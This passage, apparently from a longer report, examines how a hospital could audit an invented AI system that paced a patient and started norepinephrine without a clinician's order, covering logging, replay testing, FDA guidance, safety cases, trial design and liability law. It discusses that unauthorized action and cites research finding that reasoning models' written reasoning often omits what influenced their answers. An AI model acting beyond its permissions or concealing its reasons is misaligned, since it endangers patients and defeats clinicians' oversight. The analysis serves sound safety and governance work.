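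The log should also show how the system linked each device to the patient, which version of the model was running, and every input as it stood when the system acted. A laboratory may correct a potassium result an hour later, and an auditor who sees only the corrected value could blame the system for ignoring a value it did not yet have. For an AI agent, the inputs include its written instructions and everything its tools returned.

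A list of the options the system considered, with any scores it gave them, would show whether calling a nurse was one of them. An ICD doesn't need such a list because its programmed settings already define its options. A language model can choose from a huge number of actions, so developers have to make it record the serious candidates before it acts. If it writes the list afterward, it may be reconstructing the options it considered.

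The log should record commands and delivered doses separately. Felippe and colleagues found two studies in which communication failures between controller and pump delayed or blocked dose changes. An auditor with a log of only commands would credit the norepinephrine with a recovery even if the pump never started. The pump's count is better, but it measures what the motor pushed, not what reached the vein. Staff should therefore keep the syringe and check the tubing for leaks.

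The log should include every override, with its time and reason. If a nurse stopped the same treatment on three earlier nights, the auditor needs to know that before calling the fourth night a success.

### What an explanation from the system is worth

When no simple rule produced a decision, developers can offer a saliency map as one kind of explanation. The map marks the parts of the input that most affected the output. On an ECG, it might highlight the long gaps between beats, but it would highlight the same area whether the network was responding to a slow heart or to a loose electrode that hid some of the beats. Some maps also reveal little about what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that some popular methods still drew very similar maps after the networks' learned weights were replaced with random numbers.

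A surrogate model is a simpler program, such as a short decision tree, that developers train to imitate a more complex one. People can read the tree, but it explains the system only where the two agree. If they agree on 98% of readings and emergencies make up 2%, the tree could disagree with the system on every emergency. The developer should report agreement on emergencies separately, and the auditor should check that the tree reproduces the decision being audited.

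Auditors can read a language model's written reasoning, but it may leave out what influenced the decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had evidently changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both and may do better or worse. A hospital system could fail in the same way if it started pacing because an old note mentioned pacing, but wrote that the heart rate was too low. Auditors can still use the written reasoning as a source of suspicions to test.

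Replay with altered inputs is the best of these tools because it tests the system's behavior directly. The auditor runs the same version on the stored inputs, disconnected from any patient, and changes one input at a time. If the system still starts norepinephrine when the mean arterial pressure is a healthy 85 mmHg, low pressure didn't trigger it. If it paces only when the note about pacing is present, the auditor has found a dangerous rule that happened to work once.

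An audit needs more than one replay, because an AI agent can act differently each time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, attributes this variation to randomness in the model, changing plans and the availability of tools. It recommends testing the whole series of actions and establishing how much variation is acceptable. If the system starts both treatments in 60 of 100 replays, calls a nurse in 30 and does nothing in 10, the rescue depended partly on chance.

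Altered inputs also have to be realistic. If the heart rate is lowered but the ECG is left unchanged, no real patient could produce those inputs, and the system's response to them may mean nothing. Replay can show only what the software would have done, not whether the patient would have recovered.

### Medicine uses drugs that nobody fully understands

Defenders of the system can reply that an explanation is optional if patients recover, and that requiring one holds the system to a stricter standard than drugs. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out its main mechanism, and researchers still only partly understand how general anesthetics cause unconsciousness.

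This is a good argument against demanding a full explanation of every decision. A convincing mechanism can also mislead. Amiodarone steadies the heart's rhythm, but it didn't reduce deaths in the heart failure trial described earlier.

Doctors don't trust a drug just because one patient got better after taking it. Trials give the drug to many people, compare them with similar people who didn't get it, and count the harms as well as the recoveries. A single rescue by an AI system has no comparison group, and people noticed it because it went well. An account of that rescue leaves out any patients the system treated needlessly at other times.

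Unlike a drug, an AI system can also change from one patient to the next, because a software update can alter its behavior overnight. Evidence from last year's version may not apply to this year's. Only 14 of the papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed were mainly about whether a system remains valid over time. An unexplained system with good trial results for its current version would be in a similar position to an anesthetic, but the invented system has treated only one patient and has not been tested in a trial.

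### The audit in order

The order matters because evidence disappears and because knowing the outcome distorts later judgments.

1. Make the patients safe. A clinician makes the identity checks described earlier and takes over the running treatments. Stopping them abruptly could cause a second collapse.
2. Remove the system's ability to start or change treatment, but leave its alarms on.
3. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the waveforms and logs, keep the syringe, photograph the settings and compare every device's clock with one reference. Nobody installs an update or restarts the server until the copying is done.
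4. Establish what the system had permission to do, and who gave it.
5. Have reviewers who don't know the outcome judge whether the act was reasonable, and write down their answer before they hear how the patient did.
6. Estimate whether the treatment caused the recovery, using the signals, the delivered doses and any trials. The auditor should give a range and name the comparison, such as "compared with an alarm."
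7. Search the logs for every other time the system acted, or tried to, since someone connected it. Needless treatments that did no visible harm are the most important to find.
8. Replay the event with altered inputs, then run the same version on recordings from many other patients, including those with faints, bleeding and faulty sensors.
9. Decide whether to remove the function, restrict it or authorize it properly, make whatever reports the law requires, and tell the patient what happened.

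The second step is the most controversial because it disables a system that may have just saved a life. Suppose the ward has one such collapse every 50 nights, and automatic treatment raises survival by 5 percentage points compared with an alarm. Suspending the system for 14 nights would then have about a 1 in 70 chance of causing a death. Leaving it on for those 14 nights would carry the same risk if it treated someone needlessly once every ten nights and each needless treatment had a 1% chance of killing the patient. The hospital knows none of these numbers on the first morning, and the log search in step 7 is the quickest way to learn one of them.

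The stronger reason to suspend the system is that nobody can predict what it will do next. When an authorized pump gives a poor dose within its limits, the hospital at least knows how large the error can be. If the hypothetical system started two treatments without permission, the safeguard that should have stopped it either failed or never existed. Even if the patient recovered, the same gap might let the system give a different drug to another patient tomorrow.

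Suspension wouldn't suit every device. If an ICD acts within the settings a clinician programmed and the patient survives, turning it off during a review would remove protection that large trials support. The rule could be to suspend automatic treatment if the act was unauthorized or nobody can establish its limits, and otherwise to leave it running during the audit. If automatic treatment were suspended on the invented ward, the alarm would still call a nurse, who could start either treatment by hand.

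## What evidence could justify acting without a clinician

Before switching a system like the invented one back on, a hospital would need evidence that the next treatment would also be safe. FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices describes how makers of simpler machines, which adjust vasopressors, fluids or oxygen automatically, can gather such evidence. Most of the advice would suit the ward system, but the guidance isn't binding, sets no pass marks and makes no specific recommendations for clinical studies.

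### What FDA asks manufacturers to show

FDA sorts hazards by whether they come from the patient, the device or the user. Patient-related hazards include anything that changes how the patient responds to the treatment, such as a new drug or a change of position. Another closed-loop machine can also change that response, so a manufacturer whose norepinephrine controller might run alongside an automatic ventilator should study how each affects the other.

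Device hazards include noisy sensors, lost connections, cyberattacks and pumps that deliver more or less than the software specified. Parts already on the market need a fresh assessment, because a monitor accurate enough for a nurse to read may not be accurate enough to control a pump. The manufacturer should also check each part's past recalls and track later changes to it.

Use-related hazards include automation bias and complacency. If a device's instructions rely on a person to recognize danger and step in, FDA wants test results showing that this safeguard is adequate. A manufacturer would struggle to show that for a night ward where the nurses are down the corridor.

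The device also needs entrance criteria, the information it must have before automatic treatment begins. For the invented system, these could include a recent scan of the wristband and a slow heartbeat confirmed by two sensors. Exit criteria are the information it gives staff when automatic treatment ends, such as the current dose and the patient's condition.

In one of FDA's examples of a fallback mode, a sensor comes loose and the pump continues at a preset rate. The device reports to the user why it switched, how much drug it has given and how the vital signs have changed. The design has to allow for the user's reaction time, so if a nurse needs two minutes to arrive, the preset rate has to be safe for at least that long. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt staff to enter what they gave in the meantime, or it could exceed its limit on the total dose.

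### Testing without patients

Animal tests are for questions that calculations, bench tests and clinical studies can't answer, and the manufacturer has to explain how the animal differs from the intended patients. In entirely virtual testing, every part is a computer model, including the patient, so it is practical to run thousands of combinations of sensitive patients, slow sensors and failing pumps. The results depend on how accurate the models are, so FDA recommends checking the models' predictions against data not used to build them.

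Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real device to a simulated patient. *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* describes a rig at a US Army research institute in which a pump pulses fluid around a loop of tubing and an ordinary patient monitor reads the pressure. When a controller commands a dose of norepinephrine, a motor partly closes a needle valve and the pressure rises, with a delay and overshoot modeled on measurements from animals. The researchers tested ten controllers from three starting pressures. Some overshot the target and others never reached it, but three performed well enough for wider testing.

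A rig like this is good at catching a bad controller before it is used on a patient, but a good result is weaker evidence that a controller is safe. Animal data shaped both the rig and several of the controllers, so a controller may have done well partly because its designers had tuned it to similar responses. The rig also can't show kidney damage, so a controller could score well by raising a simulated patient's blood pressure when a real patient in the same condition would need blood.

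### What the standards and later FDA documents add

The guidance recommends several standards, and two matter most for a machine like the ward system. IEC 60601-1-10 covers the development of closed-loop controllers. Under it, the manufacturer specifies how quickly the controller responds, how far it overshoots, how long it takes to settle and how far it then stays from the target. The standard also covers disturbances, fallback modes and the data the device should log. ISO 14971 covers risk management for all medical devices. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, reduces the risks that are too high, and keeps checking once the device is in use. Neither standard sets a limit on how often a machine may shock someone needlessly, and ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to decide which risks are acceptable.

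For machine learning, the guidance calls only for manufacturers to describe the model, its training and its data, and to explain how the patients in the data represent those the device will treat.

FDA has since published more about AI, but none of it fills this gap. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes final guidance on updating AI software after authorization. Broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to finalize that draft within the next 12 months and to draft advice on generative AI, which includes language models.

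FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, gives some idea of what that advice might contain. FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and is inviting comments until October 19. The paper rates a device by how much the device does on its own and how serious the consequences of an error could be. The invented system would be at the top of both scales.

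Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares the proposed evaluation to the way doctors qualify. The device would first be tested on clinical knowledge and safety behavior, then in real or realistic conditions. Evidence for the second step could range from old patient records to a randomized trial. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* adds that FDA would evaluate the finished device and not just the language model inside it. This matters for a ward system because a model that passes medical exams could still be connected to the wrong pump.

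Adding autonomy can also raise the legal standard. Agler (2026), an FDA official, warns in the presentation *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* that a moderate-risk device may need full premarket approval once it makes its own decisions. The manufacturer then has to show that the device is safe and effective, whereas many moderate-risk devices only need to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

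### A short safety case for the invented system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Nobody could write one for the invented system as the nurses found it, because what it had permission to do is unknown. Suppose engineers rebuild it with the safeguards from the earlier sections.

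The top claim could be that automatic treatment leaves patients on this ward safer than an alarm that calls a nurse. The operating limits would restrict that claim to adults who have pacing pads and an arterial catheter in place, and whose doctor has examined them and approved both treatments for that night. The limits would also restrict the claim to one software version, cap the first dose of norepinephrine and require a nurse who can reach the patient within five minutes.

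| Sub-claim | Evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the sensors, pads and pump are all on the patient whose record the system uses | Scans since the last bed move, a test pulse before pacing, 3,000 bedside checks with no mismatch | Proof that mismatches are much rarer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Signal: the slow heartbeat and low pressure are real | Two sensors on different parts of the body, months of recordings replayed through the software | Enough true collapses among the recordings |
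| Action: pacing and a small dose of norepinephrine help | Hardware-in-the-loop tests, trials with staff present | A trial in patients whose collapse is unexplained |
| Fallback: if a part fails, the patient stays safe until a nurse takes over | Tests with sensors and pumps unplugged on purpose, timed takeovers on a simulated night ward | Takeovers on busy nights with real patients |

The claim about action has the weakest support, specifically for norepinephrine. Engineers can strengthen the evidence on identity, signals and fallback with more checks. But bench tests cannot show that norepinephrine helps someone who has collapsed for an unknown reason, and the existing trials enrolled patients whose low pressure had a known cause. Pacing is easier to justify because its effect is visible beat by beat and the pads can sense the slow rhythm. The engineers could therefore narrow the claim,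 letting the system pace by itself but having it wait for a nurse before it gives norepinephrine.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried part of this approach on the AI Clinician, the sepsis program described earlier. They defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and used past patients' records to check the program's recommendations against them. For three of the four, the program recommended fewer unsafe doses than doctors had given. They then retrained it with a reward that penalized unsafe choices, which made it safer still without worsening its estimated performance.

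This work on the AI Clinician is useful evidence for a claim about action, but only for four hazards that people had identified beforehand. Some doctors may also have had good reasons for their doses that the records didn't include. The work can't support claims about identity or fallback for a machine that controls a pump, because the AI Clinician only gave advice.

An AI agent is harder to test than a fixed rule. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover what a large model can do after training it, whereas engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification. Mirto and colleagues give "escalate appropriately" as an example of a goal that depends too much on context for a simple pass or fail test. On the ward, a tester could replace that goal with "call a nurse within 10 seconds if MAP stays below 55 mmHg after the first dose." Each such rule makes the agent easier to test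 but also more like the fixed-limit machines it was supposed to improve on.

A safety case can also become a defense of a decision that people have already made. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe anyway. Hospital staff who had just seen their system save a patient could easily make the same assumption, so someone with no stake in the system should look for flaws in its safety case.

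### How many uses it takes to rule out a rare failure

If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so n uses without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 3/n. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 uses without one. If one failure occurs, it takes about 47,000 uses, and if two occur, about 63,000.

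Existing trials are much smaller than this. In the abdominal surgery trial, the controller did not fail in any of about 26 patients, which is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 11%.

Hospitals see too few emergencies to gather this evidence quickly. *In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Andersen, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019) estimates that about 290,000 adults a year have a cardiac arrest in a US hospital. That is around 50 a year at each of roughly 6,000 hospitals, so an average hospital would need about 600 years to collect 30,000 cases. Only 19% of these arrests start with a rhythm that a shock can treat, so 200 hospitals working together would need about 16 years to collect 30,000 cases relevant to automatic shocks.

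The target is harder to reach because all four sub-claims must hold. If identity, signal, action and fallback each failed independently in 1 use out of 1,000, something would go wrong about once in 250 uses. To get the total down to 1 in 10,000, each would have to fail no more than about once in 40,000 uses. The 3,000 bedside checks in the safety case would be far too few to show that.

The proof a hospital needs depends on the kind of failure. Needless treatment can happen to any connected patient at any time, so monitoring provides data even when no emergency occurs. A rate of 1 in 10,000 patient-days would mean about 18 needless treatments a year in a hospital with 500 monitored beds. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take three million patient-days with no false triggers, which a hospital group with 10,000 monitored beds could collect in 300 days. The software wouldn't have to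 treat anyone during that time.

For patients who really are collapsing, a randomized trial may be a more sensible test than a count of 30,000 uses, because its survival rates would already reflect any deaths caused by failures. The trial would need about 1,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 30% to 35%. If suitable collapses were as common as cardiac arrests, 28 hospitals could enroll that many patients in two years. The trial could still miss a failure that kills 1 patient in 5,000, but that harm would be small compared with saving 1 more patient in every 20.

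### A staged route to the bedside

The first stage would be a silent trial, in which the software receives live signals and records what it would have done but controls nothing. This can reveal needless treatments, missed emergencies and devices linked to the wrong patient, at almost no risk. It can't show how patients would respond to the software's treatment. If the software would have started norepinephrine at 3:10 and a nurse started it at 3:14, the readings after 3:10 don't show what starting it earlier would have done.

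In the second stage, the system would advise clinicians, who could point out what it missed, such as the blood-soaked dressing. Their agreement is weaker evidence than their objections, since automation bias makes people agree too readily. In a random sample of cases, the hospital could have them write down their own choice before seeing the advice.

The third stage is confirmed action, where the system proposes a treatment and carries it out after a clinician approves. This tests the pump, the pacing unit and the patient's response. But the results cover only the treatments clinicians approved, so they can understate the harm the system would do without approval. If 5 proposals in 100 are harmful and clinicians stop 4 of them, only 1 of the 96 treatments that go ahead does harm. If a hospital then removed the approval step, 5 in every 100 would do harm.

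The system would next act within approved limits while a clinician stood at the bedside, as in the norepinephrine trials. Every override should count as a possible failure until someone has reviewed it. Researchers could also measure how long a takeover lasts. They still couldn't learn what happens when no clinician is present, because having one there makes failures less harmful.

Only a randomized trial could show whether automatic treatment saves more lives than alerting nurses. The system would treat patients in one group and sound a loud alarm for the nurses in the other. Both groups should have the same sensors and equipment, because otherwise better monitoring could explain any gain. The investigators should also count harm among all connected patients, including those who never had an emergency.

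#### Research on patients who can't consent

Someone in cardiac arrest can't agree to join a trial. A US regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, allows emergency research without prior consent under strict conditions. The patient's life must be in danger, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and earlier studies must support the prospect of a direct benefit. Researchers must also have no reasonable way to identify the likely participants in advance.

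Researchers have to consult the communities involved and announce the trial publicly before it starts. An independent committee monitors the data. Researchers must try to reach a representative or relative before treatment if there is time. Afterward, they must inform the patient or family as soon as they can, and the patient or family can then end participation.

The hypothetical patient might not qualify for the exception. Staff had already put on the pacing pads and loaded the norepinephrine, so they evidently expected a collapse and could have asked for consent that evening. It may also be hard to call the available treatment unsatisfactory on a ward where a nurse arrives within two minutes. The exception fits people who collapse without warning much better than patients already prepared for automatic treatment.

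### What a software update does to the evidence

All of this evidence applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Suppose 100 hospitals use the system in a total of 5,000 emergencies a year and the developer updates it every three months. Each version would then be used about 1,250 times, and even if it never failed, that would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 400.

FDA's final guidance lets a manufacturer agree on a plan for future changes when it applies for authorization. Brown and Szewczyk explain that changes covered by the plan don't each need a new application, though other modifications may still need one. This works best when the developer controls the whole system. Lee and colleagues warn that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice. The hospital's safety case could then apply to a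 version that is no longer in use. For automatic treatment, the contract should at least let the hospital keep a fixed version until it has tested the next one.

Some evidence remains valid after the AI is updated. This includes bedside checks of the cables, if the linking procedure stays the same, and tests of an unchanged pump. The evidence on signals and action has to be gathered again, most quickly by running both versions on the same stored recordings. If they make the same decision in all of 10,000 independent cases, they probably disagree in fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar cases. The developer must not train the new version on those recordings, because it may then do well on them but worse on new patients.

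Replay won't show whether patients respond well to a new treatment, so an update that changes the drug, dose or timing should go back to the confirmed stage. A security fix that leaves every stored decision unchanged could go ahead much faster, and delaying it would leave a known weakness in a machine that controls a drug pump.

### When no clinician can come

The strongest objection to these demands is that people also die while waiting for proof. Agler lists remote locations and military bases without expert clinicians among the places where autonomous devices could help. The Army researchers had in mind mass-casualty events, where there are too few trained people to adjust every patient's vasopressors.

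If 1,000 people a year collapse in places where help is an hour away, and automatic treatment would save 50 of them and kill 5 others by mistake, each year of delay means 45 more deaths. Collecting evidence from 30,000 uses would take 30 years and would require letting the system act, so demanding that much evidence before first use would amount to a ban.

*FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that FDA is asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. That exchange is reasonable when failures are frequent enough to notice. But if a device is used 1,000 times a year, a fault that kills 1 patient in 1,000 would cause about one death a year, in someone who was already close to death. Staff would probably blame the illness unless they audited every use.

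The objection also depends on those figures of 50 and 5, which nobody has measured. If they were reversed, the delay would save lives. Having no clinician is also less common than it sounds for a drug infusion, because someone has to put a line into a vein and load the pump. That person may be able to follow a protocol or call a doctor by video. An AED needs much less preparation, which is one reason the case for using one without a clinician is much stronger.

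A trial at remote clinics, ships and field stations could show whether automatic treatment is justified in those places. Researchers would give every site the same equipment and randomly choose which sites let it treat automatically. At the others, the local medic would decide with help from a doctor by video. The main outcome would be survival with good brain function after 30 days among everyone connected to the equipment. Better results with automatic treatment would justify using it at similar sites. A hospital ward would need its own trial, because there the machine has to do better than a nurse who is two minutes away.

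## Who is accountable in the hospital

No clinician ordered the treatments in the invented case, so an inquiry can't begin as usual by asking the person who made the decision. It has to work out who is accountable, which can mean three things. Answering for an act means explaining what happened and putting right whatever went wrong. Being to blame means having acted carelessly, for example by ignoring an alarm. Paying means compensating the patient or the family.

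The duty to pay compensation, the duty to answer for a system, and blame can fall on different people. A hospital pays when one of its nurses carelessly gives a wrong dose, even if its training and equipment were faultless. A new chief executive has to answer for a dangerous system that her predecessor bought, but she isn't to blame for it. Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement* explains that AI has no legal personality in English law, so liability for the harm it does has to rest with people or organizations.

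### One act with two outcomes

Suppose the patient recovers in one version of the invented case and dies in the other, with both treatments still running.

| | Has to answer for | Could be to blame if | Pays if the patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside staff | Their care before and after the collapse | They ignored an alarm or a known fault | Rarely in person, because the employer usually pays |
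| Clinical lead | Which patients the system could treat, and within what limits | They allowed automatic treatment without setting limits | Rarely in person, for the same reason |
| Hospital | Who connected the pump and pacing unit, and on whose authority | It skipped safety checks or kept no records | Yes, if its failure caused the death |
| Device maker | Why the pump and pacing unit accepted the commands | It knew of an unsafe connection and didn't fix it | Yes, if a defect caused the death and the law allows the claim |
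| Model developer | The model's intended uses and known faults | It sold the model for emergencies without testing it | Possibly, though a link to the death is harder to prove |

The hospital bears the most responsibility in both versions, because it connected the system and can't show that it had permission. If the patient recovers, only the last column changes, since there is little or no injury to compensate. The patient might still have a small claim for burns under the pacing pads.

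A death doesn't guarantee payment, because the family usually has to prove that someone's negligence caused it. If they argue that the system should have called a nurse, and 45% of such patients survive when it does, the claim would probably fail in England because the patient would more likely than not have died anyway. If 55% survive, the claim could succeed in full. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a man for a late cancer diagnosis that had cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. Courts in some US states, including Massachusetts, instead award damages for the lost part of the chance. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the machine, so a large payment could depend on a few percentage points in an expert's estimate.

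### The liability sink

The nurses are the easiest people to blame because they were on duty. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that AI could make this a regular pattern. A clinician can absorb unwanted liability the way a heat sink draws heat away from a machine.

When software recommends a treatment, guidance in England leaves the final decision with the clinician, who may be legally accountable for it. But the clinician didn't choose the data that trained the software and can't see how it reached its answer. They may not know, for example, that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), a policy paper from an organization that defends doctors, points out that a doctor who rejects good advice from the software could also face a negligence claim.

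Lawton and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot software gave up control less than one second before impact. The driver had no time to respond but would probably still be liable under a fault-based system like the UK's. A blood pressure controller could put a nurse in the same position if it switched to its fallback mode just as the patient collapsed. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at an English hospital trust, calls himself "a potential liability sink" in the paper's declaration of interests.

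Brand (2026), in *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice*, gives another example, a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The case isn't a pure example of misplaced blame, because US crash investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, though they also criticized Uber's safety management.

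The argument fits the invented case less well, because no clinician received a recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review, proposes that developers be liable when an autonomous tool is used correctly and causes harm, and that clinicians be liable when a tool only assists them. The review cites no country's law for this, and nobody on the invented ward could say what correct use was. The blame might still fall on a doctor who had loaded the norepinephrine as a precaution.

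The way a hospital arranges oversight can also create a liability sink. If a nurse has 30 seconds to veto each treatment but is two minutes away, the record will make it look as if she could have stopped the machine and didn't. A fairer test of her responsibility is whether she had the information, time and means to stop it.

#### Why a named clinician may still help the patient

The best argument for keeping clinicians responsible is that patients need someone they can sue successfully. Lawton and colleagues concede that a claim against a clinician takes less evidence than one against a manufacturer. The patient doesn't have to find a defect in opaque software, and the clinician's employer can afford to pay. If a hospital removed the clinician's responsibility without replacing it, an injured patient might have to sue a pump maker, a software company and a network supplier, each of which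 could blame the other two.

This is a strong argument for making sure that someone pays, but it doesn't show that a nurse has to be the one. Under vicarious liability, the employer pays only after a court finds an employee at fault. A direct duty on the hospital would let the patient sue the same solvent defendant without that finding. English law already has one such duty, the non-delegable duty, which an organization can't escape by giving the task to someone else. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that this duty will apply when National Health Service (NHS) trusts use AI.

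### The law in the United States

Negligence is mostly a matter of state law. The family has to show that someone owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused an injury. For a clinician, the standard is roughly what a competent member of the same profession would have done. No hospital is known to use a system like the hypothetical one, so expert witnesses would have to argue from how clinicians use ordinary pumps and monitors.

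A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence or for its own. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a hospital must maintain safe equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee the care on its premises and enforce adequate rules. Some states define these duties differently, but they suit the invented case well because the family wouldn't need to show that a nurse was careless.

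Product liability covers defects in design, manufacture and warnings. Many states have not yet settled whether software on its own counts as a product, and federal law can block claims over medical devices.

#### When federal approval protects the maker

The leading case on medical devices is the US Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). A doctor used a balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's hardened coronary artery, although the catheter's label warned against use in such arteries. The label also gave a maximum pressure of 8 atmospheres, but the doctor inflated the balloon to 10. It burst on the fifth inflation, and Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York law.

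They lost because the catheter had premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review. Federal law forbids states to set safety requirements for a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Court reasoned that premarket approval creates federal requirements specific to the device, since the manufacturer must build it almost exactly as FDA approved it. The Court also treated state negligence rules as requirements, which would add to the federal ones. Federal law therefore overrode the state claim, a result lawyers call preemption.

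Preemption generally doesn't protect makers of devices that FDA cleared as substantially equivalent to one already on sale, because that review concerns equivalence more than safety. In 2005, FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32. Preemption also doesn't stop states from allowing claims that a manufacturer broke FDA's rules, for instance by changing approved software without permission.

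The invented system had no approval when the nurses found it, so preemption wouldn't protect whoever assembled it. Preemption might protect the maker of a future version because, as Agler warned, a device that makes its own decisions may need premarket approval, and that approval would bar most claims about its design. The family would be left with claims against the hospital and its staff, so the strictest federal review could make the liability sink worse.

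The Court's majority argued that a jury sees the patient harmed by a design but not the patients it helped. That matters for a rescue machine, which might save ten people for each one it kills. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress had passed the law after devices injured many people, and had created no federal compensation to replace the lawsuits the majority was blocking. Both points seem right, and a compensation fund could address both.

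#### What the hospital has to report

Manufacturers must tell FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. Under 21 CFR Part 803, hospitals have ten working days to report a death to FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that injured nobody.

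The recovery could therefore go unreported. The manufacturer would have to report a dangerous malfunction, but it might never hear of one unless the hospital chose to disclose it.

### The law in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new liability rules for defective products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write these rules into national law. Injured patients must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

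Software counts as a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine. When a court judges whether software is defective, it must consider the software's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to prevent it, so a system could be defective because it missed a patient's collapse.

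Several companies may have to pay for the same injury. The manufacturer of the finished device is liable, and so is a model developer if the manufacturer built its defective software into the device. Anyone who substantially changes a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. A hospital that lets advisory software control a drug pump could fall under that rule. Public hospitals might dispute this, because the directive defines putting a product into service as using it in the course of a commercial activity.

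The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove what went wrong inside opaque software. Once patients show that a claim is plausible, the defendant has to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, patients need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

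Suppose a patient dies after the system gives norepinephrine at three times the permitted rate. That is probably an obvious malfunction, so the family wouldn't need to find the faulty line of code. If the dose was within the limits but wrong for a bleeding patient, they would have a harder case and would need the logs.

These rules would also weaken the liability sink. If a defect and a nurse's mistake together caused the death, the manufacturer couldn't reduce what it owes the family because the nurse was partly at fault, or limit the amount by contract. It could still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which might help developers of poorly understood models.

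#### Oversight and logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties that apply before anyone is hurt. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent safety assessment, as the ward system surely would. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically. Article 14 requires it to be designed so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

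The Act requires oversight that matches the risk and the system's autonomy, but it doesn't require a clinician to approve every treatment. People could therefore disagree about how much oversight a night ward needs. A stop button meets the design rule, but it doesn't help a patient if nobody is in the room to press it.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that July's amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. For about 20 months, patients will therefore be able to use the new liability rules without the AI Act guaranteeing them a log as evidence.

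The EU's Medical Device Regulation has stricter reporting requirements than the American rule for hospitals, but they apply mainly to manufacturers. Manufacturers must report an incident that might have led to a death, even if it didn't. As in the United States, they can report only the incidents they find out about.

### The law in England

English courts judge clinicians by the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, under which a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical scrutiny. In July, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a statement on how existing law applies to AI. Stevens & Bolton, a law firm, notes that the statement isn't binding and concludes that English law is generally flexible enough to deal with AI. The statement also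 covers possible negligence in not using AI, according to 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published*. If trials showed that automatic pacing saves lives, a hospital could face a claim for leaving it switched off.

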